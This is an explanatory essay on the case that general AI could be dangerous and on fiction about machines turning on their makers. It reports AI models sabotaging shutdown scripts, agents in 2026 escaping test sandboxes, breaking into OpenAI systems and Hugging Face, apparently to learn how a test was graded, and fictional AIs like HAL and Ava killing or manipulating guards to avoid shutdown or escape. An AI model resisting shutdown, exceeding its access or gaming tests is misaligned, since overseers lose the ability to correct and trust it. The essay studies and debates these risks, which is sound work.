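The argument that AGI would be dangerous has four steps. A general system could improve AI itself and become far more capable than people. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gain resources and stop people from switching it off. People do not know how to specify its goal correctly or check what goal it has. So people might be unable to correct a capable enough system.

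The argument starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing. Good described a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the original machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

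Whether this would be an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. If the problems get harder as fast as the machines get better, each redesign takes a year and progress is steady.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to prevent an intelligence explosion. AI research needs computing power, money and real-world data, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas while neglecting better ones. An AI cannot remove outside limits like these by improving its own design. If thinking and programming took 90% of the time needed for an advance and waiting for experiments took the rest, an AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would make research only ten times faster.

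But a tenfold speedup would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong about self-improvement and recommend early-warning systems for it. An August 2026 essay in their list of work, *At a glance*, concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. That is useful evidence about 2026, but we cannot infer from two case studies how long it will remain true.

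LeCun said in Seoul that no superpowered AI can suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI advances gradually in many fields. Some of the people who worry about AI agree that there may be no sudden takeover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes their scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over more and more work and decisions in the economy, culture and government, until institutions no longer serve human interests. He objects that these scenarios leave out resistance, and that people would notice, organize and fight back, as they have with earlier technologies. He is probably right that they would fight, but they might not win. Robodebt was a simple program that divided annual incomes by 26, yet welfare recipients objected to it for years before the Australian government gave it up.

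### A machine told to fetch coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same means. For example, a machine for proving theorems and a machine for selling shoes could both use more money and computing power, and neither could finish its job if someone turned it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so it would not automatically have good values.

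Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, likes to explain this with a robot that fetches coffee. In his words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the robot's program estimates the chance that each plan will end with coffee on its owner's desk, and carries out the plan with the highest chance. The owner has a remote off switch. The robot estimates a 10% chance that she will press it during the trip, perhaps because she sees it shoving people aside at the café. Disabling the switch first would remove that chance, but the delay would create a 1% chance that the café closes before the robot gets there.

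| Plan | Chance of coffee |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone and fetch the coffee | 90% |
| Disable the switch, then fetch the coffee | 99% |

The robot disables the switch because its program compares two numbers, and 99 is larger than 90. It doesn't hate its owner or fear death, and it need not be conscious. For the same reason, it would take extra money from her wallet in case the price has gone up, or order from three cafés at once, as long as each precaution made the coffee slightly more certain. A weak robot could not do much harm this way, but a more capable one would have more plans to choose from.

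LeCun objects that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and does not follow from intelligence, according to the French report *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. This is a fair answer to films about power-hungry robots, but not to the example of the coffee robot, which has no such urge. LeCun gave a better answer in a 2019 Facebook debate with Russell. He said that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers who saw it misbehave would correct the goal.

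Correcting the goal is hard. If the engineers subtract points for disabling the switch, the robot's best plan may be to stop the owner from seeing what happens at the café, so that she never thinks of pressing it. If they instead give the robot full marks for being switched off, it will no longer resist. But the café might be out of coffee, so the surest way to get full marks is to provoke her into pressing the switch. Nate Soares and colleagues analyzed attempts like these in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none fully satisfactory.

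A stronger objection is that language models do not work like the coffee robot. They do not rank every possible plan by a single number, and training can give them other habits, such as stopping when told to. So researchers have to test whether the models resist shutdown. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut them down partway through. Some OpenAI models sabotaged the script, in a few runs even after they were told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with a clearer instruction that shutdown took priority over the problems, and the models complied. A survival instinct is therefore an unlikely explanation. The models seem to have put the task ahead of the shutdown when the instructions were ambiguous, which is a milder version of what the coffee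 robot does.

### Giving a machine the right goal

The owner who sent the robot for coffee also wanted it to leave the other customers unharmed and its off switch working, but she did not think to say so. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the standard way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue, is a mistake because nobody can list everything they care about. He would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want.

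Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed how this could help in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The robot might find that the only open café is expensive and on the other side of town. It thinks it 60% likely that its owner still wants the coffee, which would make the trip worth 10 points to her, and 40% likely that she doesn't, which would make it worth −20. If the robot disables the switch and goes, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If it sets out but lets her stop it, and she does so whenever she doesn't want the coffee, the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the robot now does better by leaving the switch alone.

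This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99% sure that she wants the coffee, and she presses the switch by mistake on one in twenty of the trips she wants. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 9.4 points, while disabling it is worth 9.7. So Russell's remedy works only as long as the machine remains uncertain enough about what people want and expects them to correct it sensibly.

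Modern chatbots are a good reason to doubt that goals are as hard to specify as Russell feared. Nobody gave them a complete list of human values, yet one asked to plan a coffee run would not usually suggest shoving the customers. Chatbots learned what people tend to mean from enormous amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers. LeCun also said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

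However, a system can know what people want without acting on it, as a con artist does. Developers mostly judge a model's goals from its behavior in tests, and a model that can recognize a test might behave differently elsewhere. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology, 2026) reports that many safety researchers expect alignment, the work of making a system pursue what people intend, to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Although the claim that people cannot tell a machine what they want has become weaker since 2019, the claim that they cannot verify what it pursues is no weaker than it was then.

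### Capability and power

If people cannot verify a machine's goals, they might still limit what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability (its ability to solve problems) from its power (its ability to change the world around it). They point out that Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" mixes the two, since it includes both proving unsolved theorems and ordering materials or giving directions to people. Proving theorems is a capability, but a machine can order materials only if somebody gives it an account and permission to spend money, which people can refuse to do. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to have strong commercial reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and regulation can reinforce those reasons.

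This is probably the best objection to the argument, but it has two weaknesses. First, Gwern Branwen suggests in his case against tool AI that competition will push companies to give their systems more power. Second, some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system good at finding flaws in software can sometimes obtain access that nobody gave it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident that AI is easy to control. In their September 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Control here means safeguards outside the system, such as isolation and monitoring, which should work even if the system's goals are wrong. In their September 2026 essay, they say that control is not a solved problem and will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They admit that they were too confident that companies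 would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

### What happened in 2026

They were responding to a series of incidents that began in July. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Hundreds of agents took part. Narayanan and Kapoor say the agents were trying to find out how the test was graded.

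According to Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July, according to a newsletter from Holistic AI (2026), which sells AI oversight software. These figures come from tests of what the agents could do, so they do not measure how often agents would take such actions in ordinary use.

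People who already feared a loss of control saw the incidents as confirmation. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that once-theoretical arguments "are now being borne out by reality". It concedes that the incidents did no significant damage, but says that a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the incidents as documented signs of loss of control. The institute had rehearsed such an emergency in two exercises in 2025 and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI models could do.

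LeCun blames the engineers. He told Fortune that the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments for testing them, were leaky and badly designed (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*; Perfil, *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*). Most cybersecurity practitioners agree that the companies neglected basic precautions, as does the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who held OpenAI's management responsible. But according to Perfil, he and LeCun draw opposite conclusions, since Bessent wants companies to answer for what their agents do and LeCun sees nothing to fear.

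LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But if the agents did exactly what people asked, that is hardly comforting, because the coffee robot also does exactly what people ask. For the same reason, it matters little whether the agents acted of their own volition. The skeptical Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that they did, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware.

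The incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes go beyond what people have authorized in order to complete a task. They are not evidence of an intelligence explosion, and people did detect and stop the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor find it encouraging that the misbehavior became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks, which gave society time to react. 80,000 Hours replies that nobody can count on later incidents being as harmless. Much therefore depends on whether companies fix their controls before agents get better at hiding what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it an open question whether the public reaction will change how companies behave.

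### Should anyone build it?

In September 2026 some of the strongest warnings came from inside the industry. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill others. That risk is also a reason for caution, but it would call for limits on governments and armies as much as on AI laboratories.

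People who want to build AGI point to its possible benefits. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that more technology can solve any material problem. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues more modestly that AI could help somebody design a deadly virus but could also help develop a vaccine against all such viruses, and that a ban might prevent both. This is a stronger objection to a ban on AI in general than to a ban on superintelligence, since less general systems might be enough to develop the vaccine. Belief in AI's power does not always lead to support for a pause. *AI is not normal technology* argues that because AI is so extraordinary, the United States must not slow its defensive work.

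Other critics consider AGI mainly a sales story. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, defines "deep hype" as a promise to transform civilization at some vague future date. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but nobody can check a promise about the distant future, so it can keep attracting investment for years. He argues that the story also presents regulation as obsolete and private companies and their investors as the rightful guardians of humanity's future, which shifts power to them from democratic governments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI, since part of their market value may rest on promises to build it.

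Warnings can serve the same purpose as promises, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), the machine learning pioneer complains that people moved on from "AI" to "AGI" and now to "superintelligence", which he calls a science-fiction term. LeCun accuses those who raise the alarm of presenting themselves as ethical. Perfil also describes a suspicion that companies spread panic and ask Congress to intervene, and that the resulting laws stifle small firms and free software. It points out that LeCun is a competitor with his own approach to sell.

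A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to want independent evidence, but it does not show that the claim is false. A company can profit from a real danger, and Coxon had already left when he criticized his old employers. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) offer a better criticism in *The Stories We Govern By*, and it also applies to some of the critics. They compared texts by Andreessen; by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity; and by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which campaigns against AI's present harms. They argue that the wider movements behind these texts all tend to treat AI's course as settled, whether it leads to abundance, extinction or injustice, and so leave out the ordinary political choices about who may build which systems and under what rules.

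The complaint about concentrated power is partly independent of the argument that AGI is dangerous. Even if AGI never arrives, a few companies will have gained money and political influence from the promise of it. If it does arrive and people can control it, those companies will probably be the ones in control.

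## Stories of machines that turn on their makers

People told stories about artificial beings long before anyone could build one, and several arguments about general AI appeared in fiction first. In one legend, the owner of an artificial being can no longer reach its off switch, and an 1872 novel warns of machines that evolve until people serve them. These stories also gave the public its usual picture of AI as a being with a voice, a body and plans of its own.

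In the oldest stories about artificial servants, the servants are loyal. In Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, the smith god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens who can think and speak. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two scholars of stories about AI, write in *The automaton chronicles* (2018) that ancient tales mostly expressed hopes for a perfect servant or soldier. Suspicion came later, in medieval European stories about scholars such as Roger Bacon who built a bronze head that could answer any question. In some versions, a frightened person destroys the head.

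### Before computers

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay man that a holy man brings to life with sacred words. In the version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, golems do the housework but grow bigger every day. Each has the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") on its forehead, and its owner can stop it by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves *met* ("dead"). One man let his golem grow until he could no longer reach its forehead. He ordered it to bend down and take off his boots, then rubbed out the letter, and the falling clay crushed him. This happened because he had waited too long to stop the golem, which had never turned against him.

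Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gave the artificial being a reason to resent its maker. Victor Frankenstein builds a creature from parts of corpses and abandons it in disgust. It learns to speak by secretly watching a family, but people attack it or run away, and it murders Victor's young brother. The creature then asks Victor for a female companion. He starts to make one but tears her apart because he fears that the pair would have children who might threaten the human race. His fear is reasonable, but the creature takes revenge for her destruction by killing his best friend and his bride.

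Samuel Butler wrote about machinery in general rather than a single monster. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", he argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would one day rule the world. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed most of its machines after a scholar made the same argument. The scholar points out that many people already spend their lives feeding and tending engines, so machines could take over just by being useful, without any hostility. The Erewhonians ban everything invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they settle on after a long dispute about whether to spare a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen, which they decide to ban. Butler was partly joking, but the sponsors of the 2026 superintelligence bill had similar trouble deciding where to set the limit.

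The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from *robota* (forced labor), in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). His robots are workers of artificial flesh. Unlike Frankenstein, who made one creature, the company Rossum's Universal Robots makes millions and sells them all over the world. Its manager promises that they will make everything so cheap that nobody will have to work. Governments buy them as soldiers, and people stop having children. After a scientist makes some robots more like humans, those robots lead a revolt that leaves one person alive. As the robots surround the factory, one of the company's directors blames demand, saying the company only filled the world's orders. Gwern Branwen similarly argues that competition pushes firms from AI tools to AI agents.

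Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, disliked this plot. He called the fear behind it the *Frankenstein complex*, and a character uses the term in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). Asimov treated robots as industrial products and gave them safety features, which he called the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

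Most of his plots depend on these laws going wrong. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually tell a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to survive, from a pool with danger nearby. The robot was expensive, so its makers have strengthened the third law. Far from the pool, the order outweighs self-protection and the robot advances, but close to it the reverse is true and the robot retreats, so it runs in circles at the distance where the two are equal. As time runs out, one of the men walks into danger so that the first law outweighs everything else. In "Little Lost Robot", the humans are more clearly at fault. They have removed part of the first law from some robots because it interfered with work near radiation. When an irritated researcher tells one of these robots to get lost, it hides among 62 identical machines, and it nearly attacks the robot psychologist who identifies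 it.

### Computers with missiles

By the 1960s, writers could portray an artificial mind as a computer connected to equipment more dangerous than a robot's hands. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), by Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter, and the crew depend on him for their air. HAL has cameras and a calm voice but no humanoid body. When he reports a fault that the astronauts cannot find, they decide to disconnect him. He learns of the plan by reading their lips and kills four of the five people aboard.

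In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear weapons. The computer's builders seal it off so that no enemy can tamper with it, but then they cannot turn it off either. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet computer and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then announces that it will end war by ruling the world.

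The computer in *WarGames* (1983) is similar but shows almost no malice. After a drill in which 22% of missile crews do not turn their launch keys, a civilian engineer persuades the government to give the job to a computer, over a general's objections. A teenager looking for video games dials into it and starts one called Global Thermonuclear War. Air force officers mistake the simulated attack for a real one, and the computer starts searching for the real launch codes so that it can finish the game. It stops only after playing tic-tac-toe against itself and concluding that neither game can be won. The engineer wanted to remove the kind of human doubt that Stanislav Petrov showed a little less than four months after the film came out, when he disbelieved his computer's warning.

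*The Terminator* (1984) combined the military computer with a killer that looks human. Skynet, an American defense network, becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and later sends a robot assassin back in time. Skynet is the AI that makes the decisions, but audiences mainly see the assassin, a metal skeleton covered in skin and played by Arnold Schwarzenegger.

### After the Terminator

Later films dealt more with how people might live with such machines. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines farm humans for energy and keep their minds in a simulation of ordinary life, so most people do not know that they have lost a war. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system with no body. She eventually admits she is talking to 8,316 other people and in love with 641 of them, and then leaves with the other operating systems because humans have become too slow for them.

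In *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer comes to his employer's remote house to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious. She persuades him to help her escape, kills the employer, who has scrapped earlier models, and leaves the programmer locked in. The film presents Ava's ability to manipulate people as the threat. A capable AI could likewise persuade its guard to release it, which is a reason to doubt that isolation alone can control such a system.

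*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and its sequel *The Final Reckoning* (2025) feature the Entity, an AI that spreads through the world's networks, fakes voices and pictures, and takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another. In *The Creator* (2023), which reverses the usual plot, the United States tries to exterminate AI after a nuclear explosion destroys Los Angeles. A robot says that a human coding error caused the explosion and that people blamed the machines for it.

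### Why the machines do harm

The machines in these stories do harm for different reasons, and each would need a different remedy, though people often summarize the plots as "the machine turns evil".

| Story | Motive | How it leads to harm | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Revolt against servitude | The robots resent serving people who do nothing | Freeing the robots, or never making them able to resent anything |
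| *2001* | Conflicting orders | HAL has to give the crew accurate information and also hide the purpose of the mission from them | Telling the crew the truth |
| *Colossus* | A command carried out too well | The computer has to prevent war, so it takes power from the people who start wars | A goal that also covers what people want besides peace |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Self-defense | Skynet's operators panic and try to shut it down, so it starts a war that will kill them | A machine that lets people shut it down |

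The motives can overlap. Kubrick's film never explains HAL's behavior, but Clarke's novel does. HAL's order to keep a secret conflicts with his other orders, which causes him to make mistakes. The mistakes make the crew want to disconnect him, and he kills them in self-defense.

Only the revolt in *R.U.R.* requires a machine that minds being a servant. Colossus, like Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot, could act as it does without any feelings. Yann LeCun's argument that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution is therefore a good objection to *R.U.R.* but a weak one to *Colossus*. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is an even clearer example of machines carrying out a command too well. Its robots, ordered to serve people and guard them from harm, forbid driving, sports and sharp tools, and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy.

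Dihal explains the stories of revolt differently. According to Reviews in History, she connects them with narratives of slavery and argues that they reflect "much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools". In their joint essay, Cave and Dihal trace the fear to a wish for machines that are "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". This explanation fits *R.U.R.* and *Ex Machina* well, but it fits *Colossus* poorly because nobody mistreats the computer.

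Audiences seem to remember stories about machines as revolts even when the plot was something else. In the films *I, Robot* (2004) and *Eagle Eye* (2008), computers follow their instructions too well. The first tries to rule people in order to protect them from themselves, and the second tries to kill the president and his cabinet because it has concluded that they endanger the country. Yet *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) cites both films as stories in which machines set out to drive humanity to extinction.

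### Four hopes and four fears

Fear is only half of what people have imagined about AI. Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- **Immortality and inhumanity.** AI might help people live far longer, but they could lose their identity on the way. The Cybermen of the British series *Doctor Who*, who first appeared in 1966, were once people. They replaced their failing bodies with machinery until they had no emotions left.
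- **Ease and obsolescence.** Machines might do all the work, and then nobody would need people. In *WALL-E* (2008), robots do everything for the passengers of a spaceship, who have become too fat to walk.
- **Gratification and alienation.** AI might satisfy every desire, so that people no longer want each other. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a young man neglects his fiancée for the beautiful Olimpia, who listens to him for hours and says almost nothing but "Ah, ah!" She turns out to be an automaton, and he goes mad and kills himself. *Her* tells a gentler version with a much better conversationalist.
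- **Dominance and uprising.** AI might give its owners power over their enemies and then turn on the owners. This is the story of Colossus and Skynet, which begin as weapons against the Soviet Union.

Cave and Dihal argue that the hope in each pair becomes a fear when people lose control of the machine. This is plainly true of the last pair, but less clearly true of alienation, because Hoffmann's young man gets what he wants from a machine that does nothing unexpected.

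Whether an idea counts as a hope or a fear also depends on who is judging. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal showed British adults short descriptions of all eight ideas, and more people were concerned than excited about two of the supposed hopes. Dominance, described as smarter weapons, concerned 34% and excited 17%. Gratification, described as an AI that would be the perfect friend, concerned 30% and excited 11%. More people had heard of obsolescence (55%) than of the uprising (44%).

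### Does a plot need a general AI?

Most of the famous machines in fiction would count as general AI. HAL flies a spaceship, plays chess and comments on an astronaut's drawings, and Ava can talk about anything. Fictional machines are probably written this way because a plot needs characters, and a machine that can handle any conversation is hard to imagine as narrow. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, says in TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that a fictional AI has to be able to communicate with the other characters, which reinforces people's habit of treating fluent communication as a sign of intelligence.

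Stories give machines bodies for similar reasons. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report based on four workshops with more than 150 experts, points out that people take themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, and that films need something for actors to play. The Entity in the *Mission: Impossible* films has no body, so the films give it a human assassin for Tom Cruise to fight.

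*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto et al., 2022), a Japanese study, allows a rough test of whether fictional AIs are nearly always general. The researchers selected 115 fictional AIs with help from science fiction critics and writers. They then scored each AI from 0 to 1 on properties such as generality (the versatility of its abilities) and clustered the AIs into four groups.

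| Group | Example | Number | Generality | Consciousness | Language | Friendliness to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The forecasting computer in *Inter Ice Age 4* | 18 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Buddy | HAL 9000 | 26 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Human | Astro Boy | 46 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet | 25 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Across all 115 AIs, generality averages only about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for consciousness and nearly 0.8 for language. Most of these AIs are therefore aware and can talk, and many have quite limited jobs. The most general group was friendlier on average than the least general one, though the differences in friendliness were not statistically significant, so the scores don't support the idea that general machines are the dangerous ones in fiction. Osawa and colleagues add that the simple machines often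 harm society because they are inflexible.

The study has two limits as a test. Its experts chose works for variety and kept only the original when several AIs were alike, so a hundred imitations of the Terminator would count once. The sample is therefore a better guide to what writers have imagined than to what most people have watched. The group that includes HAL also scores low on generality, perhaps because HAL's one job is running a ship, although he can do much else.

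There are also good stories about narrow machines. The most destructive machine in film may be the one in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). The Soviet Union has built a device that will make the earth's surface uninhabitable if anyone attacks the country or tries to disarm the device. It has one task, no mind and no motive, and it ends the world because its builders had kept it secret, planning to announce it at a party congress the following Monday. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automatic factories keep making and delivering goods after a war, using up the resources that the survivors need. Dick still needed a character for the survivors to argue with, so the factory sends out a machine that can speak.

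E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) has no villain. People live underground and depend on a vast system for air, food and company. One character complains that "we cannot make it do our will now" (quoted on the blog TeachPrivacy), and the system then breaks down. In 2024 the British series *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* dramatized a real case in which the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of innocent branch managers because faulty accounting software showed money missing.

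Fiction about narrow systems exists, but its drama comes from the people in it, so few viewers would describe *Dr. Strangelove* or *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* as being about AI. Audiences think of them as stories about nuclear war or injustice, much as people stop calling a technique AI once it is familiar.

Some general AIs in fiction are kind. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, Minds far more intelligent than humans run a civilization whose people mostly enjoy themselves. Such books are harder to write because, as the Royal Society notes, stories favor conflict, and a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong is dull. The number of murderous machines in fiction is therefore no evidence of how often real ones would be dangerous.

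### Friendly robots in Japan

A plot that needs conflict can still put the machine on the hero's side. According to the Royal Society, the figure most often used to portray intelligent machines in Britain is the T-800 Terminator, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy, the hero of a manga that ran from 1952 to 1968, is a robot child who protects people. Red Circle Authors' *March of the Japanese Robot Writers* describes robots as constantly coming to Japan's rescue in the country's books, manga and films since 1945.

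This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Astro Boy's maker builds him to replace a dead son, then sells him to a circus because he does not grow, so the series begins with a creator who rejects his creature, as in *Frankenstein*. The giant robot of *Tetsujin 28* (1956) has no will of its own and serves whoever holds the remote control, including criminals. In Kobo Abe's novel *Inter Ice Age 4* (1959), a forecasting computer simulates its inventor's personality, and the simulation arranges the inventor's death.

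The stories also don't prove that the Japanese public loves robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people in seven countries about their negative attitudes toward robots and reported in 2007 that the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. The Americans were the most positive. The sample wasn't representative, since about half of the participants came from online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that Japan simply loves robots.

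The roboticist Selma Šabanović argues that Japanese researchers and officials helped create the idea of a national robot culture by repeatedly using familiar stories and traditions to explain their machines. According to Osawa and colleagues, the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson objects to the government's vision of a robot future because it tends to confirm sexist images from classic science fiction. The idea of a national robot culture also fits poorly with the response to the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. The first robots to enter the damaged reactor buildings came from an American company, iRobot, named after Asimov's *I, Robot*.

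### Scientists who read science fiction

The founders of AI knew these stories and sometimes referred to them. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In 1965, I. J. Good warned that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be docile, and added, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction."

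Kubrick hired Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as advisers on *2001*. Good had already published his worries about controlling an ultraintelligent machine, and he now helped to design HAL, the best-known fictional example of one that nobody could control. In Clarke's novel, Minsky and Good make HAL possible by discovering in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically.

According to Osawa and colleagues, the robot charters of Chiba University in Japan and of South Korea refer to Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. This is strange, because his stories mostly show how the laws fail.

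An argument for fearing general AI can be sound even if its author first met it in a story, though some critics conclude that the fear is itself science fiction. Turing needed only the premise that machines could improve beyond human ability, and he cited Butler as an illustration. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that fiction can help people judge such fears. A detailed story may make an unfounded fear look silly, or show that a far-fetched one deserves serious thought. But Jo Lindsay Walton, a critic of science fiction, finds the genre's usual questions poorly connected to real AI research. One of these is whether machines might rebel by applying their rules too literally. That question has since become more practical, as researchers now test whether models resist shutdown to finish a task.

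### The Terminator in the news

News editors also borrowed images from fiction. The Royal Society reported in 2018 that many British news outlets preferred to illustrate AI safety stories with the Terminator. According to the report, outlets that depend on advertising need familiar, alarming pictures, and journalists in a hurry take them from a standard stock. The other common image is a white plastic robot with European features, which the report connects with old racist ideas about who is intelligent.

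People on both sides of the argument about general AI dislike pictures of killer robots. Those who think the danger is overstated complain that they distract the public from problems such as biased software. The Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017) notes that real AI is often embedded in larger systems, such as those that help doctors find breast cancer. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, objects because the pictures suggest a machine with evil intentions. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, says in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about its work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". The institute has since sponsored competitions for more hopeful stories, including one for television scripts in which AI benefits everyone.

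Other groups have tried to replace the pictures. In 2021 the British nonprofit We and AI and its partners launched Better Images of AI, a free library of pictures of things such as data, hardware and the people who do the work. iMEdD Lab, part of a Greek journalism organization, used one of them for an article on how misleading images affect public understanding of AI. The library gives editors an accurate alternative, but they may still prefer a red-eyed skull because every reader recognizes it.

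TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it* observes that people tend to joke about Skynet or HAL whenever a company holds back a powerful model or an AI escapes its sandbox and hacks a website. *WarGames* is a better comparison for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to find out how a test was graded. The film's computer also attacks real systems because it is trying to do well in an exercise.

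## "Summoning the demon": what the comparison says and how it spread

On October 24, 2014, Elon Musk made a comparison that gave headline writers an alternative to the Terminator. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was speaking at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium for the centennial of its aerospace department. An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the AI field and whether AI was close to being ready.

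According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk replied that people should be very careful with AI, which he guessed was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish. He went on, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." In the stories, he said, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. When the questioner concluded that no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars, Musk answered that HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) adds that he was still so caught up in the subject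 that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

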